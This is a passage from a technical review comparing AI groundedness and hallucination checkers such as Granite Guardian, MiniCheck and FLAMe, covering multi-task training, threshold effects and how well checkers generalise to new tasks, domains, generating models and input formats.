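| TofuEval-MediaSum | 72.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
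| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 76.1 | 68.5 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| WiCE | 63.5 | 60.4 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| REVEAL | 87.7 | 87.2 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| ClaimVerify | 72.4 | 65.0 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 75.9 | 74.3 | 72.9 | 74.9 |
| ExpertQA | 59.7 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| LFQA | 85.5 | 80.8 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| RAGTruth | 76.8 | 63.0 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| Mean | 70.9 | 66.5 | 76.1 | 76.0 |

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B averages 77.4 on the same benchmark. Version 3.1 scored 6.5 points lower, and version 4.1 scores 1.4 points lower, or 1.0 points lower with reasoning turned on.

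Version 3.1's deficit looks much larger than the small gap in AUC that Padhi and colleagues found for version 3.0, and the threshold may explain part of the difference. Version 3.0 had an AUC of 0.890 on the CNN/DailyMail summaries in QAGS, whereas version 3.1 scored barely above chance on AggreFact-CNN, which draws on the same news collection. A detector that ranks claims well but has a badly placed threshold would produce this pattern. Harder summaries would also produce it, and AggreFact's summaries are more recent. If the threshold is the cause, an operator could recover much of the loss by setting a separate threshold for groundedness, without changing the model.

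The improvement in version 3.3 weakens the case that covering many risks caused the early problems. The mean rose by 5.2 points, and the two news datasets accounted for more than half of that. AggreFact-XSum alone went from 57.0 to 73.8. IBM's model still covered harm, jailbreaks and function calls, so covering them did not make the earlier weakness on XSum unavoidable.

IBM states in its documentation that, as of October 2025, Granite Guardian had been in the top three of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard "since its inception". Version 3.3 scored 76.5 with reasoning, which could have placed it third behind Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But version 3.1 scored 70.9, which is hard to reconcile with IBM's claim because GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 both scored above 75.

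Version 4.1 is the more interesting case for the cost of breadth, because IBM trained it to apply any criterion a user writes. Its accuracy on such criteria rose enormously while its groundedness mean stayed the same. Individual datasets moved a lot, however, and reasoning changes which ones:

| Dataset | 3.3 to 4.1, no reasoning | 3.3 to 4.1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 66.9 → 59.8 | 66.1 → 60.6 |
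| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 81.5 → 76.7 | 78.9 → 79.5 |
| WiCE | 72.0 → 78.3 | 77.3 → 76.7 |
| Mean | 76.1 → 76.0 | 76.5 → 76.4 |

The gain on WiCE and the loss on council meetings disappear with reasoning. The loss on AggreFact-CNN appears with or without reasoning, so it is the most likely to be real. However, that dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, and eight changed verdicts could account for the loss. An operator who checks multi-sentence summaries should retest before upgrading.

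### What pruning did to groundedness

Accuracy can fall when a smaller model has to cover several risks, as it did in version 3.2, which IBM cut from 8 to 5 billion parameters. Its F1 on harm fell from 0.79 to 0.78. Its groundedness mean fell by 4.4 points, and its score on RAGTruth, the dataset closest to a retrieval system, fell by 13.8. These are different measures, so the drops are not strictly comparable, but a 14-point loss would matter much more to an operator than a one-point loss.

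One plausible reason is that harmful content can often be recognised from a few words or the general subject of a message, while checking groundedness requires comparing every detail of a claim with a document. Removing layers could impair that comparison but barely affect how well the model recognises threats. If new risks compete with groundedness for a model's capacity, accuracy on groundedness might also fall first.

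Version 3.2 was pruned, but according to IBM Research it also gained detection of harm across several turns of a conversation and the ability to express its confidence in words. Because the model became smaller and broader at the same time, its scores cannot be used to separate the two effects.

### Why the gaps do not isolate breadth

The same difficulty affects every comparison so far. Write S(b, G) for the groundedness score of a base model b trained on groundedness data G alone, and S(b, G + H) for its score after training on G together with data H for other risks. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is S(b₁, G₁), and Granite Guardian is S(b₂, G₂ + H). The gap between them has three parts:

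S(b₁, G₁) − S(b₂, G₂ + H)
= [S(b₁, G₁) − S(b₂, G₁)] (a different base model)
+ [S(b₂, G₁) − S(b₂, G₂)] (different groundedness data)
+ [S(b₂, G₂) − S(b₂, G₂ + H)] (breadth)

IBM's results give only the total, not the part due to covering many risks. Measuring that part would require testing a Granite model trained only on IBM's groundedness data, and IBM has published no such result.

The other two bracketed terms, for data and base model, can be large. Better data raised Flan-T5-Large by 13.3 points in the MiniCheck experiments, and changing the base model made a difference of about six points in InFi-Check. The published gap is only 1.4 points, so it is compatible with breadth either helping or hurting accuracy. If Bespoke Labs' data added three points more than IBM's and the base models were equally good, the loss from breadth would be 1.4 − 3, or −1.6 points, meaning that training on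 the other risks had improved groundedness detection. If IBM had the better data, breadth could be lowering its model's accuracy by several points.

Comparing Granite Guardian with its own earlier versions avoids differences between companies, but the versions differ in other ways. Version 4.1 started from a newer Granite model, and if that model was better at reading, the improvement could have hidden a loss of accuracy from the added criteria. IBM Research reports the base model's performance on user-written criteria when simply prompted, but not on groundedness, which would have helped show whether this happened.

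A proper test would hold the base model and the groundedness data fixed and compare three training runs:

| Run | Training data | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Groundedness only | Standard |
| Broad | The same groundedness examples, plus the other risks | Each groundedness example appears as often as in the narrow run |
| Narrow, long | Groundedness only | As many steps as the broad run |

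The long narrow run is needed because a broad model trains on more examples in total. If the broad model beat only the short narrow run, the extra training might explain the gain, rather than what the model learned about other risks. The comparison would need to give all three models the same test at a fixed threshold, report AUCs as well, and repeat the training with several random seeds, since gaps of about a point may be noise.

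Repeating the test with a 2-billion-parameter model would show whether any loss of accuracy shrinks as models grow, as it should if the tasks compete for capacity. Leaving out one risk at a time would show which risks cause the loss. IBM already has the base models and the data, so the main expense would be a few more training runs on an 8-billion-parameter model.

### How tasks that share weights help or hinder each other

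Training changes a model's weights in small steps. For each task there is a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which the task's error rises fastest, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. When a model trains on groundedness and another risk together, each step combines both gradients. For a small step of size η, the change in the groundedness error is approximately

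ΔL_G ≈ −η (g_G · g_G + g_G · g_H)

where g_G is the gradient for groundedness, g_H is the gradient for the other risk, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The first product is never negative, so training on groundedness reduces its own error. The sign of the other product determines whether the second task helps. Take a toy model with two weights and g_G = (2, 1):

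| Added task's gradient | g_G · g_H | Change in groundedness error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −5η |
| (2, 0) | 4 | −9η |
| (1, −2) | 0 | −5η |
| (1, −3) | −1 | −4η |

A second task speeds up learning on the first if it moves the model's weights in a similar direction, and slows it if it moves them in an opposing one. Researchers call these effects transfer and interference. The table assumes that training on the second task is added to training on the first. If the total amount of training were fixed, each task would get half of it, and groundedness would change by −4.5η instead of −5η even with the helpful task.

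The formula covers only the training examples. A second task can help more on unfamiliar texts because it makes shortcuts less useful. For instance, a groundedness model might learn that claims with unusual names are often false. Training it on another task where unusual names don't predict the answer would make it less likely to rely on them.

Covering some of Granite Guardian's other risks seems likely to help it judge groundedness, because checking whether a document is relevant to a question, or whether an answer addresses the question, also requires comparing two texts. Detecting profanity has much less in common with judging groundedness, since the model can usually do it from the message alone.

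Conflicts can arise because all the risks share one output. A summary that accurately reports a stabbing should get "yes" for violence and "no" for ungroundedness, and only the definition in the prompt determines which answer is correct. A model that relied too little on the definition would flag accurate reports of violent events as ungrounded. An operator can test for this by comparing the false alarm rate on supported claims about crime, war or abuse with the rate on non-violent subjects.

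Padhi and colleagues missed one opportunity to sharpen such distinctions in Granite Guardian's training data. The irrelevant answer in the Peggy Seeger example, that she has lived in Britain for over 30 years, is grounded. But they took their acceptable examples for groundedness from correct answers, so the model apparently saw the irrelevant one only as a failure of answer relevance. They could also have included it with the label "grounded" with no extra work.

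Breadth can also reduce accuracy without any conflict between tasks. In the 2025 version of their paper, Padhi and colleagues say they balanced the data across risk categories and weighted samples from each category equally. With ten risks, groundedness would get about a tenth of the training. They trained for up to seven passes through the data and kept the version of the model with the lowest error on held-out examples. If those examples covered all the risks, that version was the best on average, but it may have been trained too little or too much for groundedness. A developer could fix either problem by giving groundedness more weight, though this might reduce accuracy on the other tasks.

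Granite Guardian performed better when it was built from a Granite model already trained to follow instructions than from one with only general language training, which may be a sign of transfer. The Granite Guardian paper hypothesises that earlier safety training had taught the model to distinguish desirable from undesirable outcomes. But practice at following instructions could equally explain the improvement, since every Granite Guardian prompt is an instruction.

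### Google's FLAMe: one judge trained on 102 tasks

The largest experiment on joint training for this kind of judgement comes from Google. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trained a judge called FLAMe on 5.3 million human judgements collected from 102 existing tasks. These include rating the helpfulness of chatbot answers, choosing between correct and faulty code, recognising harmless responses and checking summaries against their sources. The groundedness data include several of TRUE's datasets, and some of the safety data come from HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

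Every task is formatted as written instructions, the texts to judge and the expected verdict. FLAMe's training sampled each task in proportion to its number of examples, with that number capped at 65,536 so that a few huge datasets would not dominate. FLAMe started as PaLM-2-24B, a general model with 24 billion parameters.

Vu and colleagues tested the result on samples of up to 256 claims from each of the ten original datasets of LLM-AggreFact, none of which was in the training data. The baseline in the top row below is the score a program would get by always answering "supported", calculated from the shares of supported claims in the full datasets.

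| Model | Models' answers (3 datasets) | Wikipedia claims (1) | Summaries (4) | Long answers (2) | Mean of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "supported" | 40.0 | 31.0 | 74.5 | 69.5 | 58.8 |
| PaLM-2-24B | 34.4 | 28.9 | 68.2 | 71.7 | 54.8 |
| FLAMe | 82.3 | 77.7 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 81.1 |
| FLAMe-RM | 82.6 | 77.2 | 85.4 | 70.9 | 80.8 |
| FLAMe-Opt-RM | 77.6 | 81.2 | 84.7 | 74.8 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4 | 79.6 | 71.6 | 85.3 | 77.3 | 80.6 |

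FLAMe scored slightly higher than GPT-4, the best of the general models in the comparison. A model trained to judge code, mathematics and safety can evidently still be among the best of its time at judging groundedness.

PaLM-2's scores follow the same pattern as those of the program that always answers "supported", which suggests that it rarely rejected a claim. Part of FLAMe's 26-point gain over PaLM-2 therefore came from learning to use both answers. The scores appear to be plain accuracy, because a constant answer would score 50 on every dataset if they were balanced accuracy. By plain accuracy, a program that gave the more common answer for each dataset would score about 73. FLAMe's 81.1 is therefore on a different scale from Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's 77.4, and Vu and colleagues included no specialised checker for comparison.

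FLAMe doesn't supply the missing experiment either, because it includes no version of PaLM-2 trained on the groundedness tasks alone. Two variants come closer. One, FLAMe-RM, is the finished FLAMe trained for another 50 steps on four datasets about helpfulness, mathematics, code and harmlessness. Each step used eight examples, for a total of only 400. This training was meant to improve the score on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, and the score rose from 86.0 to 87.8. The mean on LLM-AggreFact fell by 0.3 points, and the score for long answers fell by 1.8.

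The comparison is controlled because the two models are identical up to the last 50 training steps. It suggests that a small amount of training on other tasks does little harm to groundedness, though 400 examples are far fewer than a developer would use to add a new risk. Other abilities changed more. The score on ContrSearch, a test of which continuation of a text people prefer, fell from 69.9 to 57.5, though some of that drop may be chance because the test has at most 256 examples.

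FLAMe-Opt-RM shows how much the mixture of tasks matters. Vu and colleagues took a partly trained model, trained it on a single task for up to 3,000 steps, and recorded how its scores on RewardBench changed. They repeated this for each task and rated the effect:

| Effect on a RewardBench category | Rating |
|---|---|
| Clear and stable improvement | +2 |
| Slight improvement | +1 |
| Almost none | 0 |
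| Clearly worse | −1 |

They then trained PaLM-2 again from its original state, drawing most heavily on the tasks with high ratings. The new model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, one point above FLAMe, with about a twenty-fifth of the training examples. Its mean groundedness score was 0.9 points lower than FLAMe's, with accuracy 3.5 points higher on Wikipedia claims and 4.7 points lower on claims in models' answers. A training mixture chosen for one purpose can therefore shift accuracy between kinds of groundedness check while barely changing the mean. Something similar happened with Granite Guardian 4.1.

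The same method would work for groundedness. A developer could train a checker briefly on profanity, jailbreaks, answer relevance and each other risk in turn, and measure how its accuracy on a set of labelled claims changes after each. Vu and colleagues note that the ratings are needed only once per application and that a smaller model can supply them. The results would therefore give a first estimate, with little effort, of which risks a groundedness checker can cover without losing accuracy.

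### Guard models trained on one task or several

*Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) compares narrow and broad training for other risks, including toxicity, unsafe content and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that a model will process. It tests TaskGuard, a set of models that each learn one task, against MultiTaskGuard, which learns several together. MultiTaskGuard consistently did better, with both real and synthetic training data.

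MultiTaskGuard was also easier to adapt to a new safety task. Retraining only its final layer worked better than retraining the whole model, while TaskGuard performed best with full retraining. This suggests that MultiTaskGuard's other layers had already learned most of what a new safety task required through joint training.

The result is good evidence that breadth can help, but it may not extend to groundedness. Toxic messages, unsafe requests and injected instructions have a lot in common, and a detector can usually recognise all of them from a single text. Training on more abusive language is unlikely to help a model detect a claim that mixes up a date of birth and a screening date.

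Breadth can also reduce accuracy after training, when software combines the verdicts for several risks into one decision. *GLiGuard* (2026) measures this for a guard model that returns separate verdicts on general safety, categories of harm and jailbreaking. Flagging a prompt if any of the three verdicts was positive, instead of using the safety verdict alone, raised the average F1 on five benchmarks from 87.0 to 87.3. It raised F1 by 3.5 points on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but lowered it by 6.1 points on OpenAI's moderation set because of extra false alarms. The weights were the same in each case, so the loss came entirely from the rule for combining verdicts, not from joint training, and could be avoided without retraining the model.

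Some designs rule out interference between tasks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter guard model for AI agents. Developers can add a risk by training a small classifier on the model's internal activations. The shared weights stay frozen, so adding a risk cannot change the verdicts on existing ones. The model's developers used this method to add a content safety classifier, and also tried it on Llama Guard 3. Similarly, IBM offers Granite Guardian adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise the model for one task without changing its original weights.

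Freezing a model's weights preserves its accuracy on the old tasks but may limit its accuracy on the new one, because a classifier can use only what the frozen model already computes. If the model learned to recognise harm from single messages, its activations may contain little information about whether a claim matches a document. The closest test for groundedness is the activation-based system of Singh, Paudel and Roy, which scored well below MiniCheck-FT5 on LLM-AggreFact, although its shortened training documents may partly explain the gap. An adapter can change how the model processes the claim and the document together, so it is probably the safer way to add groundedness checking to a model built for other risks.

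## Whether checkers stay accurate on tasks they were not trained for

Developers rarely train a checker on the kind of documents an operator uses, which may be insurance policies, call transcripts or laboratory reports. The language model that writes the answers may also change. Cross-task generalisation is a checker's accuracy on kinds of text, subject or error that were absent from its training data. A common worry is that a narrowly trained model learns shortcuts that work on one task and fail on the next. The evidence supports this worry much more for unfamiliar input formats, which can make a trained detector useless, than for text from a new language model, which usually lowers its score by a few points.

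### How to test a checker on unseen tasks

The simplest test uses datasets that were not in the checker's training data. MiniCheck-FT5 was trained on synthetic examples and ANLI, so the ten original LLM-AggreFact datasets were new to it, but not to ThinknCheck, which was trained on the benchmark's development set. A new dataset can still contain a familiar task. For example, a checker trained on one collection of news summaries should do well on another. Outsiders usually can't tell which datasets a large general model wasn't trained on, because its developer doesn't publish the training data.

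Leaving out a whole task is stricter. With the four tasks in TRUE, a developer would train one checker on all four, then train four more, each without one of the tasks. The cost of unfamiliarity for task t is

loss(t) = S_t(trained on all tasks) − S_t(trained on all tasks except t)

where S_t is the score on task t. The base model and the test stay the same, so the loss comes from the missing data. The price is one extra training run per task.

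*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tests a system that picks a panel of prompted judges for each text. Its developers left out one dataset at a time and retrained only the small models that estimate how reliable each judge is. The system beat fixed panels and single judges on all three left-out datasets for judging relevance in retrieval-augmented answers. But the training data still included the other datasets for that task, so the test covered new datasets but not a new task.

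The choice of threshold can change the result more than the choice of protocol. In *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues fixed one threshold for all datasets because they wanted a checker that works on a new task without any tuning. They also trained a version of MiniCheck-FT5 without its synthetic data, using only the 21,000 ANLI examples:

| Training data | Fixed threshold | Threshold tuned per dataset |
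|---|---|---|
| ANLI and synthetic data | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| ANLI only | 59.9 | 69.1 |
| Difference | 14.8 | 6.0 |

Tuning the threshold removed more than half of the deficit that the ANLI-only model showed at the fixed threshold of 0.5. The model still ranked claims fairly well on the new datasets, but 0.5 was the wrong cutoff. Tuning on a few hundred labelled claims from each task could therefore recover much of the loss.

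A threshold tuned in one domain can fail in another simply because errors are rarer there. *HalluScan* (2026) reports that thresholds chosen to maximise F1 in domains with many hallucinations gave F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar domains but 0.06 on commonsense questions, where only 5 of 200 answers were hallucinations.

Much of that drop occurs because F1 depends on the share of hallucinations in the data. A program that flags everything has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is that share. Its F1 is 0.96 on HalluScan's scientific questions, where p is 93 percent, and 0.05 on the commonsense questions. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because the same program would score 50 percent on both.

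### What an average can hide

Take two invented detectors with these balanced accuracies:

| Task | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 76 | 84 |
| Chatbot replies | 75 | 83 |
| Wikipedia claims | 74 | 83 |
| Financial answers | 75 | 50 |
| Mean | 75 | 75 |

Detector B is the better choice for three of the tasks, but on financial answers it is no better than chance. A bank that looked only at the mean would have no reason to avoid it. On a benchmark with 11 datasets, the same fall from 75 to 50 on one dataset would lower the mean by only 2.3 points, which is roughly the gap between Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and the top of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard.

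Pooling the items from all tasks into a single AUC can hide even more. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, re-examined the activation-based detector ReDeEP. These are its results for Llama 2 7B's answers in RAGTruth:

| Task | Answers with hallucinations | ReDeEP's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text from structured data | 86% | 0.40 |
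| Question answering | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summarisation | 46% | 0.58 |
| All three pooled | – | 0.73 |

The pooled AUC is higher than the AUC for any of the three tasks because it also compares answers from different tasks, and answers written from structured data contain hallucinations far more often than the others. A rule that flags all of these answers and no others has an AUC of 0.71, even though it ignores what the answers say. A detector can easily learn this rule because the structured data have a distinctive format. Dubanowska and colleagues could identify the task perfectly from the model's activations.

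Singh, Paudel and Roy compared their activation-based system with this pooled figure for ReDeEP. Their system's AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth may therefore be partly due to the same shortcut.

### New kinds of text

A well-trained specialised checker can handle unfamiliar kinds of text about as well as a large general model. The scores below are from *MiniCheck*, at a fixed threshold, for five of the ten datasets:

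| Dataset | GPT-4 | MiniCheck-FT5 | AlignScore | Flan-T5-Large, ANLI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 66.7 | 69.9 | 52.4 | 51.2 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 79.9 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 60.1 |
| WiCE | 80.4 | 72.2 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| ClaimVerify | 67.6 | 74.6 | 69.6 | 58.3 |
| LFQA | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 63.0 |

MiniCheck-FT5 beat GPT-4 on four of the ten datasets and trailed it by at most 8.2 points, on WiCE. AlignScore's respectable mean of 70.4 obscures how much its accuracy varied between datasets. It beat GPT-4 on LFQA but was barely better than chance on the CNN summaries.

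Varied training text seems to help a small checker stay accurate on new tasks. Without the training examples built from human-written documents, MiniCheck-FT5 scored 7.3 points lower on LFQA and 7.5 lower on ClaimVerify, but 1.8 higher on WiCE. How developers create the errors in the training data also matters. Tang and colleagues trained one model on summaries into which GPT-4 had simply inserted mistakes, and it did worse than chance on their claim-to-document examples, where a passage lacks one necessary sentence. A model trained on the same number of their more careful document-to-claim examples beat every earlier checker they tested on those claim-to-document examples.

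Detectors that rely on activations generalised much less well to other tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a simple classifier on question answering in RAGTruth. Its AUC was 0.57 on other questions, 0.53 on summaries and 0.51 on text from structured data. When they moved five methods from RAGTruth to SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, the AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. These detectors were weak even on familiar tasks, so their accuracy could not fall much further. They also never compare the claim with the document directly, which may be why they depend on features of a particular dataset.

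It is harder to tell whether broad risk models stay accurate on tasks they were not trained for. On TRUE, Granite Guardian scored higher than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on dialogue and lower on summaries, but differences in training data could explain both results.

### New subject domains

Specialised checkers may struggle with financial calculations. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 3.6 points higher than Qwen3-4B, a small general model, on LLM-AggreFact, but 8.3 points lower on the seven test sets that Liu, Yang and colleagues used, which include financial calculations. The two comparisons use different measures, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Checking a calculation takes arithmetic, and MiniCheck's training data is built to teach a model to combine stated facts, not to compute new ones. Qwen3-4B also reasons in writing before it answers, which should help with arithmetic.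 However, the seven sets differ from LLM-AggreFact in more than subject, so finance may account for only part of the reversal.

The best evidence from science comes from SciHal 2025, a competition to detect hallucinations in a research assistant's answers. The organisers took real users' questions, retrieved abstracts and generated answers, then had a language model insert errors into three quarters of the claims. Entrants had to label each claim as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable.

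Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, describe the winning entry among nine teams. It combines three encoders, which are small models that classify text instead of writing it. Their F1 scores, weighted by the size of each class, were:

| System | Training on SciHal data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three encoders | Yes | 0.60 |
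| DeBERTa | Disputed claims | 0.57 |
| DeBERTa | Undisputed claims | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | None | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, prompted, majority of ten runs | None | 0.43 |

Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, came fourth with a similar result. Their DeBERTa model scored 0.58, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.45 with reasoning turned off and two examples of each label in the prompt.

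The encoders had been trained on SciHal's own data, so their results don't show that small trained models handle new domains better than large general ones. The two DeBERTa rows show how much this training mattered. "Undisputed" claims are those that an expert and a language model labelled the same way. Further experts settled the labels of disputed claims, which went into the last training batch and the test set. When trained on undisputed claims, DeBERTa matched DeepSeek-R1, which had no SciHal training. Nearly all of DeBERTa's advantage over the best prompted model came from training on claims selected in the same way as those in the test set.

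That selection also put prompted models at a disadvantage because it removed the claims a language model had labelled correctly from the start. Schopf and colleagues found near-identical claims with different labels. An encoder can learn such labelling habits from examples, whereas a prompted model follows the written definitions.

In SciHal, training on about 1,500 labelled, disputed claims was enough for a small encoder to beat much larger models on the same kind of claim. Scientific vocabulary helped much less. SciBERT, an encoder trained on scientific papers, scored only 0.35 in Galimzianova and colleagues' tests. Their DeBERTa model scored 0.75 on held-out training data but only 0.58 on the test, so an operator who validates a checker only on easy, undisputed claims will overestimate how well it performs.

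Results from medicine suggest that a checker's accuracy often does not carry over to other tasks in the same domain. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) covers detectors that use the internal activity of medical language models. One detector for BioMistral-7B was trained on the PubMedQA dataset. It scored 0.95 on that dataset's artificially generated questions, 0.74 on its labelled questions, and 0.50 and 0.47 on two sets of medical exam questions. Because scores can vary this much within medicine, a hospital should test a checker on its own type of document even if the vendor already has medical results.

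Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tests detectors on pharmaceutical documents. It uses PlaceboBench, the company's own benchmark of 483 model-written answers to questions from healthcare professionals. The company's detector was right on 94.4 percent of the answers, and six competing tools were right on 53.6 to 62.3 percent. Blue Guardrails built both the benchmark and the winning product, so its own score deserves little weight.

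The competitors' scores are more informative, though they come from the same interested party. According to Blue Guardrails, flagging every answer would be right about 45 percent of the time, so flagging none would be right about 55 percent. The six included MiniCheck and RAGAS. RAGAS, software that used GPT-5.2 as the judge here, scored 62.0. If these figures are even roughly right, a large general model does not solve the problem of long regulatory documents.

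The accuracy of general models also varies between tasks. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small prompted models judge whether an answer is correct without a grounding document. The best were right on 92 to 97 percent of mathematical answers but only 76 to 80 percent of answers to HellaSwag, a commonsense test. The gap between mathematics and general subjects ranged from under 10 to nearly 40 points, depending on the model family. An operator with no labelled data from a new domain should probably start with a large general reasoning model, but should expect its accuracy to vary too.

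Moving from planted errors to real ones is also difficult in any domain. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors trained on peer reviews into which a language model had inserted errors. The best one found all 20 genuine hallucinations in 1,161 real reviews, with a false alarm rate of 22.1 percent. At that rate, there would be about 250 false alarms, and roughly 13 of every 14 flagged reviews would contain no hallucinations.

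### New generating models

Language models change every few months, so a checker soon has to judge text from models released after it was trained. In several tests, a change of model did little harm to accuracy. The *HalluPeer* detectors were trained on errors written by Qwen3-32B. When Mistral and Llama models wrote the errors instead, the F1 for the first of three tasks changed by only 0.01 to 0.02. A detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), trained on GPT-4o-mini's mathematical answers, also remained accurate on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. It did worse on code, and its developers concluded that they needed broader training data. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), activation-based detectors built on one model also worked well on text written by others.

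Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found a larger effect. They trained judges to choose the correct answer from a pair, using answers from older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. In the main test, on mathematics, every combination of three base models and three training methods was less accurate on the newer models' answers.

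That comparison overstates the problem, because a stronger model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. A fairer test gives old and retrained judges the same new answers. In that test, retraining on newer answers always helped, by anywhere from almost nothing to 7.6 points. Judges trained on newer answers also did about as well on older answers as the judges they replaced, so updating a judge carries little risk. These results cover only the correctness of answers to mathematical and multiple-choice questions. Groundedness checkers may become outdated more slowly, because they can compare the claim with a document.

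The results are much bleaker in *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark later used to test Vectara's FaithJudge. It measures how well detectors judge summaries by recent models. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors, including GPT-4o as a judge and Vectara's HHEM, on summaries from ten models. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the final 750 summaries and discussed their disagreements.

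| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | 62.3 |
| o1-mini, simple prompt | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 56.2 |
| MiniCheck, three models | 50.1–55.2 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0 |
| AlignScore-large | 52.0 |

Testing detectors only on cases where they disagree lowers their scores. When two detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such cases is 50 percent however good they are elsewhere. If five detectors are each right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, they will disagree on 67 percent of the questions, and each will be right on only 70 percent of those.

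The MiniCheck models were not used to select the cases, so this arithmetic does not apply to them directly, but cases on which five detectors disagree are likely to be hard for other detectors too. Bao and colleagues warn that the ranking may not hold for ordinary summaries. FaithBench also has no matching set of summaries by older models, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the newer models. It is best used to compare detectors on hard cases, where general models had a modest lead.

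Mittal and Mittal (November 2026) reported in *Does the Ranking Hold?* that the ranking of detectors almost reverses from one small model to another. They tested compressed versions of two 3-billion-parameter models, the kind that run on a phone or laptop. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.80, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse.

| Detector | AUC, Llama 3.2 3B | AUC, Qwen2.5 3B |
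|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between repeated answers | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions between repeated answers) | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Confidence in the chosen words | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy (variety of meanings in repeated answers) | 0.691 | 0.892 |

This figure is based on four detectors and 200 questions per model. Llama answered 12 of the questions correctly and Qwen 5, so each AUC depends on how a detector scored those few correct answers. Qwen's four AUCs are within 0.04 of each other, and the confidence intervals overlap for both models. Four detectors can be ranked in 24 ways, and 4 of those give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would disagree this strongly one time in six.

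None of the four detectors is a groundedness checker either. The models answered from memory, and the detectors measured only the models' confidence or consistency. Engineers who rely on such signals should test them on the model they will use, but the audit provides no evidence that document-based checkers lose accuracy when the generating model changes.

On balance, a new generating model affects checkers' accuracy the least of these changes. A prompted general model has a small advantage because it was not trained as a checker on older answers, which can become outdated, but retraining a specialised checker can remove some or all of that advantage.

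### New input formats

Fine-tuned judges fail most clearly when the format of the task changes. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four models whose developers had trained them to grade chatbots' answers. Some had learned to choose the better of two answers, and others to give one answer a score. These are the results for one of each:

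| Judge | Choosing the better answer (accuracy) | Scoring one answer (correlation with reference scores) |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B, trained to choose | 82.4% | 0.40 |
| Prometheus-13B, trained to score | 24.6% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 0.74 |

Each judge performed close to or better than GPT-4 in its own format but poorly in the other. When Huang and colleagues had Prometheus score the two answers separately and then compared the scores, its accuracy rose from 24.6 to 54.2 percent. The format therefore accounted for about half of the gap between Prometheus and GPT-4.

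Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turned these judges into task-specific classifiers that no longer respond to instructions. One judge, Auto-J, scored 58.3 percent at finding factual errors in question answering when instructed to look for them and 59.6 percent with its original instructions, while GPT-4 scored 72.5 percent. They also trained a DeBERTa classifier, about a twentieth of the judges' size, on each judge's data. The classifier came close to the original judge or beat it on three of the four tests. Many texts in the fourth test were probably too long for it.

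These results show that an operator can't turn a trained grader into a hallucination checker by rewriting its prompt. None of the four judges had been trained specifically for groundedness, so this is not evidence that groundedness checkers fail in the same way.

Later work suggests that checkers lose accuracy on new tasks more because of narrow training data and the training method than because of fine-tuning itself. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter judge trained for general use, which beat a specialised judge of the same size by 10.5 percent on average. FLAMe, trained on 102 tasks, had already matched GPT-4 on groundedness datasets it was not trained on.

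*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to judge images. Both versions were trained on yes-or-no questions about single images, then tested on choosing between two images. The version trained to imitate example verdicts did poorly. The version trained with reinforcement learning reached a macro F1 of 82.2 on safety, but only 60.6 on whether an image matched its description.

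In *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025), however, a 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to judge descriptions of charts was worse than its base model at judging descriptions of molecules.

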